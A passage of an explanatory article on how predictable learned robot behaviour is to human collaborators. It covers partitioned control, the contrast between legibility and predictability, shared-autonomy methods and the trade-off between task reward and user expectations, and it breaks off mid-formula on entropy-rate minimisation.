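# Predictability of learned robot behaviour in human-robot collaboration

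## What does it mean for a learned robot to be predictable?

In human-robot collaboration, predictability is how well a given person can anticipate what a robot will do next from what they know of the robot and its task. It is a particular concern with robots that have learned their behaviour, because nobody wrote that behaviour out step by step and the people nearby know it mainly from watching. Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining In-distribution States*, give a household example. Sally has often watched her assistive robot arm carry cups of coffee and tea. To water her flowers, she asks it to carry a cup of water over the flower bed and, as it moves, turns its wrist by remote control to pour the water out along the way. She expects the arm to keep travelling at its usual steady pace whatever the wrist is doing. But the arm learned to carry cups without spilling them,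 and with its wrist turned it may start to move erratically and ruin the watering.

### What the arm has learned

The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cup, and how far the cup tilts. An *action* is the robot's next command, such as a small movement of the hand or a turn of the wrist. The *policy* is the learned rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it senses. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that engineers find such rules very hard to write by hand because the rules have to turn a large amount of sensor data into motor commands. Engineers therefore have the robot learn the rule from feedback.

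That feedback can be a *reward*, a numerical score for what the robot does. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts the policy over many attempts to maximize the total reward. Sheidlower and colleagues trained a real cup-carrying arm this way. The arm lost reward for every time step before the cup reached its destination, and lost more if it spilled by turning the wrist too far or moving too fast. It gained a large reward on arrival, and no part of the reward depended on the person watching.

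*Learning from demonstrations* uses examples instead of a score. A person steers the arm through the job several times, and in the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the algorithm fits a policy that reproduces the person's actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as ordinary regression, in which the algorithm minimises the difference between the policy's predicted actions and the person's.

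One complete run of a policy on a task is a *rollout*. For Sally's arm, that means picking up the cup, carrying it and stopping at the destination. An *out-of-distribution state* is a situation unlike those in some reference set, which may be the robot's training data or what the user has seen. In a state unlike its training data, a policy may have little to guide its actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how an early error brings a policy learned from demonstrations to a state that the demonstrator rarely visited, where a further error is more likely. A spilling cup is out of distribution for Sally, who has watched only successful rollouts. If the robot often spilled during training, however, it may have a well-practised response to spilling that Sally has never seen.

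### Predictable to whom?

Predictability therefore depends on both the robot and the particular observer's experience. Sheidlower and colleagues build this into their notation, where $D$ is the set of rollouts a user has seen and $W_D$ is the user's expectation, a function from the robot's current state to the state the user thinks will come next. A user with a different $D$ has a different $W_D$, even if the policy is the same. As a reasonable working assumption, the researchers suppose that a user in an unfamiliar state expects the robot to do whatever it did in the most similar state the user remembers. They leave open how people really form their expectations.

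Predictability differs from determinism because it depends on the observer. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, but it can still confuse the person watching. When 18 people tried the watering task, with beads in place of water, one version of the arm always stopped moving along its path while beads were pouring out. This rule is simple and sensible for a robot that carries liquids, but someone who has seen only clean deliveries has no particular reason to expect it and may need a moment to react while the beads pile up in one pot. Many participants reported figuring out the rule after some trial and error.

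Another version of the arm ran the original policy unaltered, and it veered off its path when the wrist turned. Even so, 5 of the 18 people learned to wait until the cup had almost reached the far end of the flower bed before pouring, so that the arm moved back across the flowers as the beads fell. Most of them needed nearly the whole 60-second trial to work this out. The policy stayed the same throughout the trial, but those five people came to know more about it. A policy can also be random without surprising anyone. If it draws its actions at random from a narrow band around the usual path, it is not deterministic, but an onlooker would hardly notice.

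Reliability, which is how often the robot succeeds, is also distinct from predictability. An arm that knocks over every tall glass is unreliable, but it is fairly predictable to anyone who has seen it happen twice, and they can move the glass beforehand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, varied the robot's success rate and its style of movement independently. They had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Left uncorrected, the arm would succeed in either 25% or 75% of 64 placements. It moved by a short, efficient path, which they called "predictable", by a path that revealed its target early, or by one that at first headed for the wrong place.

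Frequent failure can make a robot hard to predict by leaving people unsure of its goal, even if it moves towards each possible goal just as they would expect. On a failed trial, for example, the arm might take the shortest path to a hole of the wrong colour and surprise a supervisor who expected it to go to the correct one.

Transparency is the loosest of these words. It usually means that people can inspect how a system works or obtain an account of it. Predictability, as Sheidlower and colleagues use the term, concerns the robot's behaviour during the task, in contrast to explanations given before or after. Sally could anticipate the arm well from long habit while knowing nothing about neural networks, and a printout of every number in the policy's network might not help her predict what the arm will do when she turns the wrist. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) note in *Explicability?*,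 a taxonomy of such terms, that some planning researchers call a robot "transparent" when its behaviour reveals its goal, a property most roboticists call legibility.

### From goal to motion, and from motion to goal

The distinction between predictability and legibility goes back to *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). The paper argues that the two properties depend on opposite inferences and can conflict, so a robot that moves as people expect may still leave its intentions unclear. Predictability is how well the robot's motion matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can correctly infer it from the motion so far. A fuller treatment, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), borrows an example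 from psychology. If we know that someone wants coffee, we expect them to pour beans into the grinder, and if we see them pouring beans into the grinder, we infer that they want coffee.

Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table and a robot hand reaches for the one on the right. Someone who knows the goal will expect the hand to go straight there. For much of the way, though, a straight reach would suit the left cup nearly as well, so an onlooker who does not know the goal has to wait. If the hand swings out to the right at the start, the onlooker can tell the goal early, which makes the motion more legible, but the informed observer sees a path they did not expect, which makes it less predictable. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) still explains the distinction with two adjacent targets of this kind. The conflict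 depends on the scene. It disappears with a single cup, and the closer together two cups stand, the wider the swing has to be. With three in a row, the most legible reach for the middle cup is the straight one, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour.

To put numbers on this, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to pursue its goal efficiently. Let $\xi$ stand for a trajectory, the whole movement of the hand over time, and let $C[\xi]$ be its cost by the observer's standard of efficiency, which might simply be its length. The most predictable trajectory is then the one with the lowest cost, and the score falls exponentially as the cost rises:

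$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

A cost of zero would give a score of 1, and each further unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

Legibility requires a probability as well. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after watching the hand from its starting point $S$ up to time $t$, and let $T$ be the movement's duration. Legibility is a weighted average of this probability over the movement:

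$$L(\xi) = \int_0^T w(t)\,p(t)\,dt$$

The weights $w(t)$ add up to 1 over the whole movement and are larger for earlier moments. One choice is to make $w(t)$ proportional to the time remaining, $T - t$. A trajectory scores close to 1 if its goal is clear from the start, and much lower if the goal stays unclear until the end.

The probability comes from the same cost $C$, by way of Bayes' rule. For each possible goal, one works out how much of a detour the motion would be if that were where the hand was going: the cost so far, plus the cheapest way of finishing from the present position, minus the cheapest way of getting there from the start. If $V_G(q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ from position $q$, then after the hand has moved from $S$ to $Q$ along the path $\xi_{S\to Q}$

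$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \exp\big(-(C[\xi_{S\to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S))\big)\,P(G)$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal beforehand.

In this made-up example, bending a reach makes its goal clearer but its path less predictable. A robot reaches for the right-hand of two cups, each 10 units from where its hand starts. Paths are scored by their length, and the observer begins with no preference between the cups. Halfway along a straight reach, the hand has travelled 5 units and has 5 left to the right-hand cup, or 5.4 to the left-hand one. Compared with the direct 10-unit paths, the detours are 0 and 0.4 units, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of about 60%. At a comparable point on a reach that bends outwards, the hand has travelled 5.4 units and has 5.6 left to the right-hand cup, or 7 to the left-hand one. The detours are now 1 and 2.4 units,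 and the probability is about 80%. But the bent reach is 11 units long in total, compared with 10 for the straight one, so its predictability score is only about 37% as high.

In some two-goal scenes, a trajectory can mathematically become more and more legible while its predictability falls without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost $C$. Their user studies confirmed that, beyond a certain point, people stop guessing between the cups and suspect that the robot is doing something else, so legibility depends on a minimum of predictability.

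The weakness of this approach is that the robot's designers have to guess $C$, which stands for what the observer expects. For a two-armed robot called HERB, researchers prepared one reach with the higher predictability score (0.54 against 0.42) and another with the higher legibility score (0.67 against 0.63). People did not find the first reach any closer to what they had expected than the second. When the researchers asked five more novices to describe the path they would expect, they got five different answers, which a formula with a single $C$ for everybody cannot capture. One novice thought that HERB's hand was too big and would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object; another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

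### How the terms are used now

Researchers in automated planning, who mostly deal with sequences of discrete steps, also use the term *explicability* for how closely a robot's plan matches the plan the observer would expect. This resembles predictability in the 2013 sense, so the planning literature gives "predictability" a narrower meaning. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores it by how many ways of finishing the observer thinks remain open once the robot has begun, with fewer ways giving a higher score. A plan can score high on one measure and low on the other. If an arm can pass a vase on either side by equally short routes, both plans are explicable, but nobody can say in advance which one the arm will take. Conversely, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an arm that sets off on an absurd detour may leave itself only one way to finish, which makes it predictable from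 then on even though nobody would have expected the plan as a whole.

Roboticists have largely kept to the 2013 usage. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define predictability as whether someone who knows the task and the environment can anticipate the robot's motion, and legibility as whether the observed motion reveals the goal. Together the two make up what they call behavioural intelligibility, which they set beside safety and accurate public beliefs about what a robot can do. Their formula for predictability dispenses with the assumed cost:

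$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s)$$

Here $p_H$ is the probability that a model of human expectations assigns to the robot's trajectory, $g^*$ is the robot's actual goal, $s$ is the context and $N$ is the number of time steps. If $p_H$ is proportional to $\exp(-C)$, the new score ranks trajectories with the same goal, context and number of steps in the same order as the old one. The new score also lets researchers fit $p_H$ to movements that people have demonstrated or corrected, so they don't have to assume that everyone expects efficiency.

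Pagliarani and colleagues also distinguish predictability from safety, correctness and legibility. A robot built to limit its contact forces can be hard to anticipate, and a predictable robot can still hurt somebody. An assistive arm may do its job correctly yet leave a person unsure whether it is about to hand over a cup or set it down, which is a failure of legibility. An arm whose goal is clear may still jitter or change course abruptly on the way.

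Sally's difficulty is of this last kind. She chose the destination herself, so she would learn nothing from a more legible reach. She needs the arm to keep moving as she has learned to expect after she takes over the wrist. In this arrangement, called partitioned control, the user steers some dimensions of the robot's action while the policy controls the others.

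## Why should a robot stay predictable when the user controls part of it?

When Sally waters the five flowers, she will turn the wrist while the policy carries the cup along the bed. To give each flower an equal share, she has to choose a tilt that suits the speed she expects from the arm. She bases that estimate on watching it deliver coffee and tea. If the arm stops over the second flower, a tilt that would have watered all five evenly will flood that one, even though she turned the wrist exactly as she meant to.

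Sheidlower and colleagues base their case for predictability on plans like this, in which a user who has watched a robot work thinks of a new use for it. The user plans the part they will control and relies on a prediction of what the robot will do for the rest. If the prediction is wrong, the plan fails, even if the robot is acting well by its own reward. For example, an arm that swings away from the flower bed to cut short a spill may be doing what its training rewarded.

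Sally could instead watch the arm and adjust as she goes, and in some tasks that would be enough. If the arm were carrying a lamp and she were aiming it, an unexpected movement would leave the light in the wrong place for a second or two. If it were carrying a cup of water, the same movement could cause a spill that she couldn't undo. The argument for predictability is therefore strongest where mistakes happen quickly and are hard to undo, and weak where the user has time to correct them.

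She could steer the whole arm herself, but a robot hand moves in six dimensions (three of position and three of rotation), and a joystick usually controls only two or three at a time. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), early assistive systems often made users switch manually between modes, such as one for moving the arm and another for rotating the wrist. Pouring evenly from a moving cup is awkward if moving and pouring need different modes. If the policy controls the path, she can use the joystick for the wrist.

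### The formal statement

Let $S$ be the set of possible states and $A$ the set of possible actions. Partitioned control splits the actions into $A_U$, those open to the user, and $A_R$, those open to the robot, with

$$A_U \cap A_R = \{0\}$$

For Sally, $A_U$ contains the turns of the wrist and $A_R$ the movements of the hand through space. The only command in both sets is 0, which means staying still, so neither the user nor the robot can override the other in the dimensions the other controls.

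The robot's learned policy for carrying cups is $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the action it selects in state $s$. The transition function $T$ gives the state that follows an action. If $u$ is Sally's command to the wrist, then $u \circ \pi^*(s)$ is the joint action, which combines her wrist turn with the policy's hand movement, and $T(s, u \circ \pi^*(s))$ is the state the cup ends up in.

Sally's expectation $W_D$ must now account for her own command as well as the rollouts in $D$, since she does not expect a cup to stay upright while she is tipping it. The researchers write this expectation as $W_{D,U}$, or $W$ for short, and $W(s)$ is the state she expects to follow $s$. The function $d$ measures how far apart two states are, in whatever way suits the task. The distance between the state Sally expected and the one she got is a natural measure of her surprise.

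The robot should act as if it were in a familiar state $s'$, taken from $D$, when

$$d\big(W(s),\,T(s, u\circ\pi^*(s))\big) \;\geq\; d\big(W(s),\,T(s, u\circ\pi^*(s'))\big)$$

The left side is Sally's surprise if the policy responds to the real state, and the right side is her surprise if it responds to $s'$. On both sides, the cup really is tilted and Sally's command $u$ is the same, so only the policy's input differs.

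As an invented example, suppose the cup is 40 cm along the bed and Sally has already tipped it. She expects it to be at 42 cm at the next time step, still above the flowers. In response to the spill, the policy would move the hand 1 cm back and 3 cm to the side. If $d$ adds up the position differences, the surprise is 3 + 3 = 6 cm. If $s'$ is the same point on the bed with the cup upright, the policy moves the hand forward 2 cm, as Sally expected, and the surprise is zero. A worse choice of $s'$, from the end of a delivery where the arm slows to 1 cm per step, would leave a surprise of 1 cm. It would still satisfy the inequality, which requires only that $s'$ produce no more surprise than the real state.

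The inequality does not refer to watering, so the robot needs no description of the new task. But nobody can evaluate it directly, because the true $W$ is in Sally's head. Sheidlower and colleagues propose it as a basis for simulating users, setting learning objectives and scoring algorithms. Their own algorithm, IODA, instead uses the familiar state nearest to the current one. The inequality also has no term for harm. If the cup held hot coffee and someone's hand were underneath it, swinging away from the spill might be the better movement, however much it surprised Sally.

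### How steering one part disturbs the rest

A policy that has behaved steadily for months may stop doing so because the user has taken over part of the robot. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that any policy learned from demonstrations will meet states that differ somewhat from the recorded ones. Sally, however, creates a large difference on purpose and maintains it for as long as she pours. She may be taking the policy into states that its training didn't cover and that she has never watched it handle.

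The cup-carrying arm lost reward for turning its wrist too far, so its policy presumably learned to keep the cup level. Once Sally controls the wrist, the policy's wrist commands have no effect. The hand still makes the movements that went with those commands, but they may make little sense without the matching wrist movements.

More training will not necessarily help, as a simulation by Sheidlower and colleagues illustrates. They trained two policies to reach any goal within a flat workspace, then gave a simulated user control of one axis of movement while the policy kept the other. The user tried to visit two points outside the workspace on the way to the goal. One policy had lost reward during training for leaving the workspace. It moved erratically outside, and the user reached both points only half the time. The other policy had also lost reward for moving along its own axis while outside,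 which encouraged it to wait until it was back inside. This waiting kept the user from reaching the points, a problem that could not be seen in the policy's successful rollouts.

### When the robot predicts the user

Most research on sharing control of a robot has studied the reverse problem, in which the robot estimates what the user wants. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace the idea to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. They also mention a 2000 proposal by Debus and colleagues in which the robot controls the orientation of a cylinder while the user inserts it into a socket. That division of labour is much like Sally's, except that the designers knew the task beforehand and could choose the robot's part to suit it.

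Dragan and Srinivasa describe many such methods as blends of two policies. If $U$ is the next position the user asks for and $P$ is the one the robot predicts they want, the arm moves to

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

where the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the robot does. At 0.5, a user who steers 4 cm to the left of the predicted position moves the arm 2 cm to the left of it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that the weighting should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. To find $P$, the robot first estimates the user's goal, and it can do so by the same comparison of detours that lets an onlooker infer a robot's goal from its motion. Here the robot is the onlooker.

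Blending of this kind gives little help until one goal stands out. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, therefore kept a probability $b(g)$ for every possible goal $g$ and had the robot look for the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state, $u$ is the user's input, and $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally for goal $g$ afterwards. If a canteen, a block and a cup are all ahead of the hand, moving forward lowers the cost for all three, so the arm can start moving before the user has shown which one they want. The method assumes that users steer towards their goal as if they had no assistance.

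Later methods have dropped some of these components. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, avoids the weight $\alpha$ by treating the user's input as a disturbance from which the robot's own movement recovers. Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, needs no explicit list of goals, because the system learns from demonstrations which actions people tend to take and shifts the user's command towards them. Researchers still study goal estimation. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) combines it with planning and outperformed rival methods with every type of simulated user, including one whose commands were noisy and one who often repeated the last command. But simulated users who simply head for a target have no expectations about the robot, so this kind of test cannot measure whether the robot's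 behaviour would surprise a person.

None of these approaches suits Sally well. The one by Javdani and colleagues requires a set of possible goals with a cost function for each, and the set for a cup-carrying arm is unlikely to include "pour evenly along the way". If Yoneda's system had learned only from careful deliveries, it would tend to bring her wrist back upright. Some methods can add new goals, but Sheidlower and colleagues point out that the user must first demonstrate the task, or a similar one, without assistance. Under partitioned control, Sally does not have to convey her purpose, but she does have to predict what the arm will do.

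### Users of blended control make forecasts too

When a user and a robot share control, each may need to predict the other. In a 2012 study by Dragan and Srinivasa, eight people steered a robot towards objects on a table with two kinds of assistance. Timid assistance never took over completely, while aggressive assistance took charge once its confidence passed a threshold. When the aggressive assistance headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it to regain control. When it headed for the right one, some followed along without realising that they were no longer in control, because the arm moved as they had intended. Participants commented that assistance was good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing".

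Javdani and colleagues found something similar with ten participants, all experienced in robotics. Their new method was faster than blending and needed less user input, but participants tended to prefer blending, giving an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method). The preference was not statistically significant in this small group. One participant complained that the new method "did things that I was not expecting". Some of those who liked it had changed their strategy, letting the arm do most of the work and making only small corrections. They must have been anticipating the assistance. The method assumes that people do not do this, an assumption Javdani and colleagues want to remove.

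*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) comes closer to testing whether users need a forecast of the robot's actions. In the study, 27 people wearing augmented-reality headsets grasped objects with a robot under blended control. One group saw no graphics about the robot's intentions, another saw a sphere around the object that the robot had inferred as the goal, and a third saw the sphere and images of the robot's hand at points along its planned path. The sphere alone made no significant difference to how predictable people found the robot. The sphere and path together raised the ratings, and people in that group left the controls alone for a larger share of each grasp. Apparently, people needed to know the route as well as the goal before they would hand over control. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed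 a small benefit from the sphere. Because the forecast came from a display, the study shows that users value a forecast, but not that familiar motion is the best way to provide one.

Researchers have begun to model how users respond to the robot. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) model users at several levels. Users at the lowest level ignore the robot's contribution, and those at higher levels respond to some model of the robot's policy. They note that a real operator's model may be incomplete or wrong. So far they have evaluated the approach in simulation, and it is still the robot that estimates the user's behaviour.

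A user surprised by the robot can do less about it under partitioned control than under blending. Under blending, the user can push back in the dimension where the arm went wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, outside a few contrived cases, some command from the user will always get a stalled arm moving again. Sally has no command for the arm's path. She can affect it only through the policy's response to her wrist, and she would have to predict that response to make use of it.

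### Predictability as a requirement of teamwork

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) made the argument from planning before this work on learned policies. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, they applied it to human teams and to the automated systems that join them. They argue that when people's tasks depend closely on one another, each person can plan only by accurately predicting what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to do this through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures. Mutual predictability is one of their basic requirements for joint activity, alongside an agreement to work together, shared background knowledge and the ability to redirect one another.

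Klein, Woods and colleagues give an example of two parties acting on the same machine. When ice on an aircraft's wings makes the lift uneven, the automation may compensate without the crew noticing until the automation is near the limit of what it can correct. The pilots may then take over too late, or unprepared. Klein, Woods and colleagues also warn that a system that keeps adapting to its operator may become less predictable, which may make operators reluctant to adapt to it. This is a problem for assistance that adjusts to each user. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-armed teleoperation, attributes lower satisfaction with its adaptive assistance partly to mild unpredictability early in the task, while the system was still adjusting to the operator.

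*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned the teamwork argument into three requirements for designers. Partners should be able to see the relevant parts of each other's situation (observability), rely on each other's next actions when planning their own (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability). Johnson and colleagues add that meeting one need can create another. A blind person who takes a guide dog because they cannot see then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, Sally lets the policy carry the cup because she cannot steer everything at once, which creates a need to know where the cup will be.

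Of the three requirements, she depends most on predictability. She can watch the arm, but she sees a change of course only after it has begun, and she cannot direct the path at all. Her predictions have to make up for both limits. A button that told the arm to keep going would let her rely less on prediction, so the teamwork argument does not make predictability the only solution to her problem.

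### Where the user's forecast comes from

To match Sally's expectations, a robot needs some estimate of what they are. It can form one by assuming that users extrapolate from the closest familiar case. A tipped cup halfway along the bed resembles an upright cup halfway along a delivery, and the upright cup kept moving, so Sally would plausibly expect the tipped cup to keep moving too. But the estimate depends on which features make two states close. If tilt matters more to Sally than position, the closest case she remembers might be a cup that tilted slightly as the arm slowed to set it down, and she would expect the arm to slow. Sheidlower and colleagues say that closeness varies with the problem and the user, and that a mathematical distance is only a proxy for it.

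Some users may not extrapolate from the robot's past behaviour. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that people often use their own thinking to guess what a teammate is thinking, although this does not usually work well with automated agents. Someone who would stop walking if they spilled their coffee may expect the arm to stop too, and be surprised if it kept moving. A user who reasons from the robot's purpose might expect the same, since responding to a spill would make sense for a robot that delivers drinks.

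The user's expectations can also change during the task. Once the arm has swerved with a tipped cup, that rollout joins $D$ and becomes the closest familiar case. If an algorithm still works from the original, uneventful deliveries, the user may no longer expect the steady motion it produces. Most participants in the watering study wanted to use the robot again, partly because they thought they would do better now that they knew what to expect. The closest-case assumption is safest for a first attempt by someone who has seen many uneventful rollouts and has thought little about why the robot moves as it does.

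## How does predictability differ from maximising task reward?

Task reward measures how well a policy does its job, and predictability measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches what a particular person expects. The two often go together, since people tend to expect efficient movement and many rewards favour it. But an arm that never moves is perfectly predictable and useless, and in the watering study a policy that carried cups well veered off its path once people turned the wrist. Training for reward alone ignores the user's expectations and leaves much of the robot's behaviour unspecified.

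### Many policies can earn nearly the same reward

Very different movements can produce results that a reward function ranks equally. *Trajectory First* (2025) presents several distinct, near-optimal policies for pushing a box and for pressing a button. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows similar variety in simulated walking bodies. In one group of policies trained together on a single task, the gaits differed in which feet carried the body and how often those feet touched the ground.

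The walking study compared only policies that passed a quality filter. Without a filter, some rival methods looked very diverse on a simulated four-legged robot, but many of their policies kept the robot nearly still and differed mainly in which legs it held in the air. A gait can pass a filter and still earn less reward than the best one, so the study is evidence that good policies vary, but not that they earn exactly the same reward.

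Both studies set out to find variety, but it also appears by accident. Training usually starts from random numbers, and a different random seed can lead to a different policy for the same task. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for robots that insert a peg into a hole. Some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing and tended to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained policies from several seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. This test probably rules out the drop-and-catch policies, which would also startle anyone standing nearby, but it selects for reliability, so a reliable policy that moved just as oddly would pass.

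In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), simulated infants learned to roll over. Each trained model always rolled in one direction, left for some and right for others, so an observer could predict the direction only after watching that model a few times. The rest of the movement was harder to predict. One model that the researchers examined closely used its legs and torso differently depending on how it started, but they could not work out which starting conditions led to which pattern.

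### Reward says little about rare situations

Maximising expected reward means weighting each situation by how often the policy gets into it. Suppose a well-trained arm spills in one run out of 1,000, and the better of two responses to a spill earns 5 more units of reward. Choosing the better response raises the average by only 0.005 units, a difference that noise in training can easily hide. The policy's behaviour in a state it never reaches during training has no effect on the average, but Sally's pouring may put the arm in such a state.

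Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show how much can stay hidden in this way. They trained 100 policies to drive a simulated taxi, which had to pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The policies learned from the same demonstrations, taken from an optimal policy for completing five jobs, and differed only in their random seeds. Using software that works out every possible run of a policy, the researchers found that 82 of the policies always completed the five jobs and behaved identically while doing so.

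The policies relied on different inputs, even though their five-job runs were the same. When the researchers asked five of them to do seven jobs, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time, and two never did. Someone who had watched all five complete thousands of five-job shifts could not have told them apart. The policies learned by imitation, but any reward calculated from the five-job runs would also have given all five the same score.

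### Some algorithms reward randomness

A robot that always repeats the first decent solution it finds may never discover a better one. Many algorithms therefore add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Santana explains that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has an extra term in its objective that penalises low-entropy policies, which concentrate their probability on one or a few actions, so that the robot keeps trying alternatives.

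If the bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy's choice, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value. If two routes are worth 10 and 9.8, a robot with $\alpha = 0.02$ takes the better route almost every time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it takes the better route about 73% of the time and the other about 27%, so a person waiting at the far end cannot be sure which to expect. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the optimal policy under such a bonus gives some probability to every action, even very bad ones.

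This is a limited problem, because engineers can switch off the randomness after training and have the robot take its average action every time. A bonus for entropy, or randomness, can even make a robot more cautious. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that, when failure carries a penalty, policies trained with more weight on entropy may give up some reward to stay further from failure states. Near the edge of a table, for instance, a random movement is more likely to end in a fall, so a robot with this bonus does better by staying further from the edge. The paper argues that robustly safe behaviour can therefore emerge without separate safety constraints.

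Sheidlower and colleagues trained their cup-carrying arm with soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus. They used the same algorithm in their simulation because earlier research had found it relatively robust in unfamiliar states. The arm still behaved erratically when people turned its wrist, so a bonus that helps a policy cope with unfamiliar states does not ensure that users can anticipate what the robot will do in them.

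### What the user's forecast is worth

An optimal, well-trained, deterministic policy can still be the wrong choice for a team, because the robot's reward does not include what the user could do with a correct prediction. Suppose an arm can bring a cup to the table by two routes. Route A earns 10 units of reward, and the user predicts it with probability 0.1. Route B earns 9.8, and the user predicts it with probability 0.9. A correct prediction lets the user add 5 units, for example by having a saucer ready in the right place.

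Trained on its own reward, the robot takes route A. The team as a whole can expect

$$10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 10.5$$

from route A and

$$9.8 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.3$$

from route B. The robot gains 0.2 units by taking route A, and the team loses 3.8.

More generally, let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the rewards, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the probabilities that the user foresees each route, and $v$ the value of a correct forecast. The team does better with route B when $R_B + p_B v > R_A + p_A v$. If B is the easier route to foresee, this means

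$$v > \frac{R_A - R_B}{p_B - p_A}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so Route B is the better choice if a correct forecast is worth more than 0.25 units, a twentieth of the value assumed above. When many policies earn almost the same reward, the numerator is small, and a modest benefit to the user is enough to make the more predictable policy the better choice.

If a wrong prediction also does $c$ units of damage, such as flooding a flower, then $v + c$ replaces $v$ and the case for route B gets stronger. If nobody is planning around the robot, $v$ and $c$ are both zero and route A is correct. Route A also becomes the better route again, even with $v = 5$, once the user has seen it often enough to predict it more than 86% of the time.

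### Would a better reward solve the problem?

A critic could say that the robot in this example had the wrong reward, since an algorithm can also maximise the team's total. If the designers had included the user's 5 units and a model of what the user foresees, ordinary reinforcement learning would have chosen route B. On this view, predictability is part of a complete reward rather than a separate goal.

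The critic is right in theory, and in some workplaces the suggestion is also practical. If the same worker fits the same part after every delivery, the designers can measure how often the worker anticipates each route and how serious a mistake is, and include both in the reward.

But the designers of a household robot do not have these numbers when they train it. In the setting Sheidlower and colleagues describe, both the user's true expectation and the new task are unknown. The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ depend on what Sally will have seen the arm do before she tries something new. The value $v$ depends on what she tries, and it is much higher for pouring water than for aiming a lamp. When the arm learned to carry cups, she had not yet thought of watering the flowers.

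Pagliarani and colleagues propose a way to estimate the user's expectations, which are part of what is missing. People first demonstrate the movements they would choose or approve of, and a model fitted to these demonstrations gives each trajectory a probability. The estimate is that probability multiplied by the chance that people would let the trajectory run without interrupting it. If two movements are equally common in the demonstrations but people interrupt the first half the time and never interrupt the second, the second gets twice the weight.

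Their worked example is a humanoid robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. They recommend a reward that puts predictable motion first when the robot is unsure how people nearby will move, and gives more weight to performance, such as speed, when the robot is more certain of their movements and they are far enough away. This accepts much of the critic's point, since it puts the user's expectations into the reward. But this approach requires demonstrations for a known goal in a matching context, and Pagliarani and colleagues call the resulting estimates proxies that need testing on people and conditions outside the original sample. Designers can anticipate a task like handing over a cup, but for tasks they cannot anticipate, they could instead train the robot to behave in ways that almost anyone could easily predict.

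### A penalty for uncertain behaviour

Predictability-Aware RL, or PARL, takes this general approach. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, count a robot as predictable if standard statistical methods can easily predict its next state from its past ones. They measure this by the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty per time step about the next state. PARL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

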